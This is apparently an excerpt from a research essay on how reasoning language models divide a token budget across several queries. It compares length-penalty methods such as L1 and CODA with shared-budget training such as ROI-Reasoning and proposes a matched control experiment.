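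If all the queries share one context, training each query only on its own reward is not enough to make training myopic. The text for query 7 depends on activations from query 3, so the gradient from query 7's reward can still shape those activations to make query 7 easier. To prevent this, the developer has to block the gradient at the boundary between queries, as Wu and colleagues did between tokens. Training four copies of the model, one for each combination of including or excluding later rewards and blocking or allowing the gradient, would separate the effects of the rewards and the gradient. Saving tokens for later queries should depend mainly on the later rewards, while pre-caching in the activations should depend mainly on whether the gradient can cross between queries.

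## Comparing with models trained under a length penalty

A reasoning model can learn to save tokens even if its training never rewards it for performance on later queries. Many developers train with a length penalty, which lowers the reward as the model uses more tokens on a query, just to make answers cheaper. The resulting model may stop early on easy queries, give up on hopeless ones and score better when several queries share a budget, without weighing one query against another. This makes it a useful negative control, a comparison case that lacks the suspected cause. If a model trained on shared budgets uses 100 fewer tokens on the first query when valuable ones follow, and a length-penalized model does the same, then shared-budget training is not the explanation for the savings.

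### How a penalty sets the thinking budget

In its simplest form, the reward for an answer of $t$ tokens is

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda t,$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Most current methods combine such a reward with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes $G$ answers to the same query, and each answer gets an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average:

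$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The model learns how long to think from the lengths it samples, without being given a target length.

For example, take four answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, with $\lambda = 0.0001$. If all four are correct, their advantages are 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15, so the model learns to give shorter answers. If only the two longest are correct, the advantages are −0.35, −0.45, 0.45 and 0.35, so it learns to think for longer. If all four are wrong, the advantages are the same as when all four are correct, so it learns to give up quickly. This looks like abandoning a hopeless query to save tokens for the next one, although the model was trained on each query separately.

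Some versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. When every answer in the group is correct, the rewards differ only because of length. Dividing then turns an advantage of 0.15 into 1.34, and the result would be the same for any positive $\lambda$, so a tiny penalty shortens answers to easy questions as strongly as a large one.

A length penalty doesn't always shorten a model's thinking by much. *The Halt Vector* (2026) analyses 3,000 problems with eight attempts at each, and reports that a single token limit would leave about 52% of the problems without a useful training signal, because some take about 2,000 tokens and others 7,000. In its training runs, a plain length penalty reduced thinking on a set of competition problems by only 5.9%, and separate budgets for each problem reduced it by at most 4.5%. A model that changed so little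 would make a poor control, so experimenters should first check how much the penalty shortened its thinking.

### L1 and CODA

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow a token count in its prompt. They added an instruction to think for $n$ tokens to each mathematics problem, with $n$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n - t|, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003.$$

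A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7. The resulting model, L1-Exact, uses the requested number of tokens whether or not the problem needs them. A further round of training produced L1-Max, which treats $n$ as a ceiling:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha(n - t) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big).$$

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. With the same $\alpha$, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.5 if it uses exactly $n$ tokens, 0.8 if it uses 1,000 fewer and 0.2 if it uses 1,000 more. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length.

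Multiplying by correctness makes the price of a token depend on difficulty. Let $p(t)$ be the chance of a correct answer after $t$ tokens and $v(t)$ the clipped factor. The expected reward is $p(t)\,v(t)$, so while $v$ is between 0 and 1, another token is worthwhile as long as

$$p'(t) > \frac{\alpha\, p(t)}{v(t)}.$$

The right-hand side is small when the model will probably be wrong, because extra length then has little expected reward to reduce. Hard queries therefore have a lower expected penalty per token than easy ones, even though the formula contains no measure of difficulty.

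On mathematics benchmarks, L1's answers differed from the requested length by about 3% on average. L1-Exact was about 1% less accurate than a copy of the base model trained without length control under the same context limit. L1-Max matched that copy's accuracy, in some cases with half as many tokens as L1-Exact. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute this to L1-Max adjusting its token use to the difficulty of the problem.

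CODA, a method from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, needs no requested length. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and the share that are correct, $s$, serves as a measure of how easy the problem is. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

$$r = 1 + 0.2\,(w_{\text{hard}} - w_{\text{easy}})\,\sigma(\ell).$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length relative to the group's average, in standard deviations, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The weight $w_{\text{easy}}$ rises from 0 at $s = 0.75$ to 1 at $s = 1$, and $w_{\text{hard}}$ rises from 0 at $s = 0.25$ to 1 at $s = 0$. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, a correct answer one standard deviation shorter than average earns 0.96, and one that is one standard deviation longer earns 0.89. If 2 of 16 are correct, the shorter one earns 1.03 and the longer one 1.07. For problems of medium difficulty, length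 doesn't affect the reward.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model. SVAMP is a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and AIME 2025 is a hard competition. Accuracy is an average over eight benchmarks. ASRR is another penalty that depends on difficulty.

| Training | Tokens on SVAMP | Tokens on AIME 2025 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 812 | 7,389 | 65.5% |
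| Plain length penalty | 312 | 6,247 | 64.4% |
| ASRR | 272 | 5,950 | 64.1% |
| CODA | 203 | 7,275 | 65.6% |

Without a penalty, the model used 9 times as many tokens on an AIME problem as on a SVAMP problem. The ratio was 20 with the plain penalty and 36 with CODA. An allocator can therefore learn to use far more tokens on hard queries than on easy ones even when every reward depends on a single query.

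CODA penalizes each token less on hard queries instead of applying the same penalty to every query, so its allocation is not the best way to divide a fixed budget. If queries shared a tight budget, a model trained this way would probably use too many tokens on the hard ones.

### Penalized models on several queries at once

Pan and colleagues tested 34 models on multi-problem prompts, including L1 and its base model, DeepScaleR, which allows a direct check of the negative control. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of it that other researchers had trained with a length penalty. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

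| Model | One problem per prompt | Several problems per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 63.7% | 37.1% |
| L1-Exact | 55.9% | 44.8% |
| L1-Max | 57.6% | 46.0% |
| Distilled R1, 7B | 71.9% | 43.9% |
| With a weaker penalty | 71.2% | 48.2% |
| With a stronger penalty | 69.1% | 48.8% |

All four penalized models did worse than their base model on single problems and better on several at once. Their training had never rewarded them for leaving tokens for another problem. A shortage of tokens does not seem to explain the difference, since raising the output limit from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 hardly changed the results. Pan and colleagues point to overthinking, which a penalty reduces on every problem. A better score on multi-query prompts is therefore not evidence of cross-query optimization. Because they compared accuracy, we don't know whether L1 also spends fewer tokens on the first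 problem when the later ones are worth more.

### Where a per-query reward can still connect queries

Before using a penalized model as a control, experimenters should check that its training treated each query separately, including when it normalized lengths. CODA compares an answer's length with the lengths of other answers to the same query. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes a penalty that also does this, scaling each length by the shortest and longest answers in the group. If a developer instead normalized lengths across a batch of different queries, the penalty per token on one query would depend on the others in the batch. The model couldn't learn to adjust to the other queries, because they aren't in its input, but the mix of queries would affect the average penalty it learns.

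Training text that contains several questions is a more serious problem. Suppose a math problem has parts (a), (b) and (c), and the software cuts off every response at 4,000 tokens. A long answer to part (a) can then keep the model from reaching part (c), so the model gets a little training in sharing a budget across questions. A length penalty without a cutoff doesn't have this effect if the parts are independent, because the penalty per token is the same in every part. Removing multi-part problems from the training data is an easy precaution.

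The starting model may also have had relevant training already. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) reports that the Korean company Naver trained a reasoning model with both of L1's rewards, using token limits from 1,024 to 16,384. Someone who downloads a released model may not know whether its developers used a length penalty, grouped questions or both. The penalized copy and the shared-budget copy should therefore start from the same checkpoint. The comparison can then subtract any habits both copies have from pretraining, such as following exam advice.

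### Training on a shared budget

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, put three math problems into one prompt and limited the whole response to 5,120 tokens. The reward combined the share of correct answers with a smaller term for correct formatting and included no length penalty. A long solution to the first problem could still lower the reward by leaving too few tokens for the third.

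Their follow-up, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, compares the incentives mathematically. Suppose $\Delta\ell$ extra tokens raise the chance of solving problem $i$ by $\Delta p_i$. With a per-query penalty, the expected reward changes by

$$\Delta p_i - \lambda\,\Delta\ell.$$

With a shared budget, the change in the expected number of correct answers is

$$\Delta p_i - \sum_{k \in D} p_k,$$

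where $D$ is the set of problems that the model no longer has room to finish and $p_k$ is the chance that it would have solved problem $k$. For example, 500 extra tokens might raise the chance on problem 1 from 0.6 to 0.7. At a price of 0.0001 per token, they are worth 0.05 whatever comes later. With a shared budget, they are worth 0.1 if everything still fits, and −0.5 if they crowd out a problem that the model had a 60% chance of solving.

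Models trained with these incentives gave shorter responses even when they had only one problem to solve. In the original experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 40% to 63% fewer tokens than its starting model on five single-problem benchmarks. Its accuracy rose on three and fell on two, including from 40.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025. A 4-billion-parameter model used 16% to 32% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose on all five. The follow-up used a limit of 8,000 tokens for three problems, and its 4- and 8-billion-parameter models used 22% and 24% fewer tokens on single problems.

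A model given a single problem has no later problems to save tokens for, so anticipation can't explain these savings. Some of them probably came from cutting waste, since accuracy often rose, and the rest may come from a habit, like the learned reserve described earlier.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding a length penalty to their reward. Accuracy fell to zero, even when they gave correct answers five times the weight of the penalty, so their experiments provide no working penalized model for comparison. Their conclusion that hard limits are fundamentally better than penalties seems too broad, because the plain penalty in the CODA experiments lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

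### The matched comparison

A matched comparison would train two copies of one base model on the same groups of problems, using the same prompt format. Both copies would receive several problems at once and solve them in a fixed order. In the penalty arm, the reward for each problem would be its score minus a penalty per token, and would apply only to the text written for that problem. In the shared-budget arm, the problems would share one budget, and the sum of their scores would be the reward for the whole response.

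The problems and format have to match because putting several questions in one prompt shortens reasoning by very different amounts on different tasks. Srivastava and colleagues found that batches of 15 reduced o1's reasoning tokens per question by 90% on a simple letter puzzle but by only 26% on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. If one arm used letter puzzles and the other used exam problems, this difference could look like an effect of training.

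The two arms can share nearly all their code. The penalty arm omits the off-diagonal terms, through which the score on one problem adjusts the text for another, and subtracts a penalty for each token from the score on each problem. The experimenter should block gradients at the boundary between problems, as in the test for a myopia gap between queries, and set the penalty so that both copies of the model use about the same number of tokens on single problems.

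Each copy then takes the paired test in which only the later queries change. Subtracting the anticipation effects gives

$$\Delta = A_{\text{shared}} - A_{\text{penalty}}.$$

The numbers in this illustration are invented. They are the average tokens spent on the first query when each later query is worth 1 point or 5 points.

| Training arm | Later queries worth 1 point | Later queries worth 5 points | Anticipation effect |
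|---|---|---|---|
| Per-query penalty | 1,900 | 1,780 | −120 |
| Shared budget | 1,950 | 1,500 | −450 |

The difference between the two anticipation effects is −330 tokens. The penalized copy's 120 tokens might come from imitated exam advice or from the higher numbers in the prompt, so only the remaining 330 are evidence that shared-budget training had an effect. If each anticipation effect has a standard error of 50 tokens and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 71 tokens and a 95% interval of roughly −470 to −190.

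That interval doesn't account for the randomness of training. Two penalized copies with different random seeds might have effects of −40 and −260, so one copy per arm would be weak evidence. The experimenter should train several copies per arm and treat the copy, not the query, as the unit of comparison.

Subtraction can also hide any foresight that both copies inherited from the base model's pretraining, because it would cancel out. A difference near zero would therefore mean that shared-budget training added nothing measurable, though both copies might still anticipate later queries.

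The result may also depend on whether the experimenter compares changes in tokens or percentage changes. Yang and colleagues tested their 1.5-billion-parameter model and its starting model with one to five problems per prompt. On AIME 2025, going from one problem to five reduced the starting model's tokens per problem from 8,482 to 2,458 and the trained model's from 3,173 to 930. The starting model's reduction was much larger in tokens, but both reductions were 71%. On AMC 2023, the starting model's use fell by 20% and the trained model's by 62%. These averages cover every position in the prompt, so they don't measure anticipation. They do show why the experimenter should choose the scale before looking at the results.

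### ROI-Reasoning

*ROI-Reasoning*, by Zhao, Tian, Qi and Sun, comes closest to the shared-budget arm because it trains a model to allocate tokens among problems and then tests it with the problems in different orders. Each exam contains three mathematics problems: one from grade school, one from a set of competition problems and one from the much harder AIME. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, receives all three at once but must answer them in order. The budget per exam is 1,024 tokens in training and either 1,024 or 512 in testing.

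Training has two stages. In the supervised stage, the model learns to write a label before working on each problem, indicating fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, more than 512, or a decision to skip the problem. Zhao and colleagues built the training examples from the model's own successful answers, labelling each by the number of tokens it used. If every sampled attempt at a problem failed, they made skipping the correct response. The examples included single problems and sequences of three.

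The reinforcement learning stage uses the reward

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ is correct and its cost label was accurate}].$$

The model writes 12 responses to each paper, and every token in a response receives the same advantage, based on $R$. The update doesn't divide by the standard deviation, since doing so could bias the model's choice of length.

To measure sensitivity to order, Zhao and colleagues compare each score with the score on the same problems arranged from easy to hard. They call the relative loss reference-order regret:

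$$\text{Reg}_B = \frac{S_B^{\text{easy}} - S_B}{S_B^{\text{easy}}},$$

where $S_B$ is the average number of correct answers with budget $B$. With 512 tokens, the untrained model scored 0.55 in the easy-first order and 0.15 with the AIME problem first, for a regret of 0.73. The table shows results on hard-first papers for several kinds of training.

| Training | Score, 1,024 tokens | Regret | Score, 512 tokens | Regret |
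|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Supervised, with cost labels | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Supervised, with cost labels, then reinforcement learning | 1.12 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Supervised, without cost labels | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning only, without cost labels | 1.15 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

At 512 tokens, the supervised stage produced 0.66 of the total gain of 0.78. Even without cost labels, supervised training raised the score to 0.76, so most of the improvement required neither cost forecasts nor reinforcement learning. The final stage raised the score but also slightly increased regret, because the score in the easy-first order rose more.

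These results don't imply that training on a shared budget contributed little. The supervised stage also used sequences of three problems, and Zhao and colleagues selected some of its examples by keeping only sequences with three correct answers. If responses had a length limit, that selection could favour early answers that use fewer tokens. Reinforcement learning alone also did slightly better than the full method at 1,024 tokens, so the improvement attributed to each stage depends partly on their order.

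The most revealing results come from the model trained only by reinforcement learning. Its regret was 0.04 with 1,024 tokens, the budget it had trained on, but 0.50 with 512, although the prompt gave the new limit. When the budget halved, a forward-looking allocator with reasonable forecasts should have cut its early work, and even a pacing allocator should have spent less. This suggests that the model had learned a stopping habit suited to 1,024 tokens. Alternatively, it might have recognized the tighter limit but been unable to solve the problems with fewer tokens.

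### What low regret leaves open

Regret, like any test based on order, can detect a greedy allocator but can't distinguish a forward-looking one from a fixed-price one. The fixed-price explanation is plausible here because Zhao and colleagues assigned the skip label to a problem according to whether attempts at that problem had failed. A model that applies this rule to each problem separately will leave more tokens for the next one, even if the next problem has no effect on its decision to skip.

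Accuracy by position fits this account. On hard-first papers with 512 tokens, full training raised accuracy on the first problem from 7% to 11%, on the second from 6% to 39%, and on the third from 2% to 43%. The model stopped wasting tokens on the first problem without losing accuracy there, and a good length penalty could plausibly have taught it to do the same.

Larger budgets made little difference. On hard-first papers, the fully trained model earned 37.3% of the available points with 1,024 tokens, 37.6% with 2,048 and 37.7% with 4,096. A fixed habit would produce this pattern, but so would a ceiling on what a model this small can solve. Token counts would help distinguish these explanations. If the model uses no more tokens on the AIME problem when its budget rises to 4,096, it may be following a habit. If it uses far more and still fails, it has probably reached the limit of its ability.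 Running the skipped problems alone with a large budget would show whether skipping them lost any points.

Zhao and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions, with a budget of 512 or 256 tokens for three questions, and reported token use by question order for the supervised model. On the hardest question, the model used an average of 44.6 tokens when it came last and 37.9 when it came first. Accuracy on the easiest question was 38.5% when it came first and 61.6% when the hardest question came first. They attribute this to the model saving tokens on the hard question for the others. The numbers don't fit that explanation well, because the model saved only 6.7 tokens on the hard question but used 22 more on the other two combined. Total use in the hard-first order averaged 155 tokens, well below even the 256-token budget. The model may have learned to be brief on the first question,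 but it apparently didn't need those tokens later.

In another analysis, Zhao and colleagues gave the harder mathematics problems more points. They rescored existing answers, which the models had generated without being given the new values, so the results can't show whether point values would change how a model allocates tokens.

*ROI-Reasoning* doesn't compare its method with a model trained under a per-query length penalty. Its baselines are untrained models, prompting methods and versions of the method with parts removed. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from learning to use less compute on some problems to leave more for others, and how much came from learning when to stop on each one.

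The cost labels would let the missing experiment run with unusually little compute, because the model writes its label for the first problem before doing any work. An experimenter could keep the first problem and the budget fixed, and follow them with either two problems that the model usually solves at moderate length or two that it never solves. An allocator that plans ahead should skip a difficult but solvable first problem less often when the later two are ones it never solves. Each run could stop after the first label, a few tokens into the response, so running thousands of pairs would be feasible. The control would be a copy trained on the same papers with the same labels, but with a per-query penalty instead of the summed reward.
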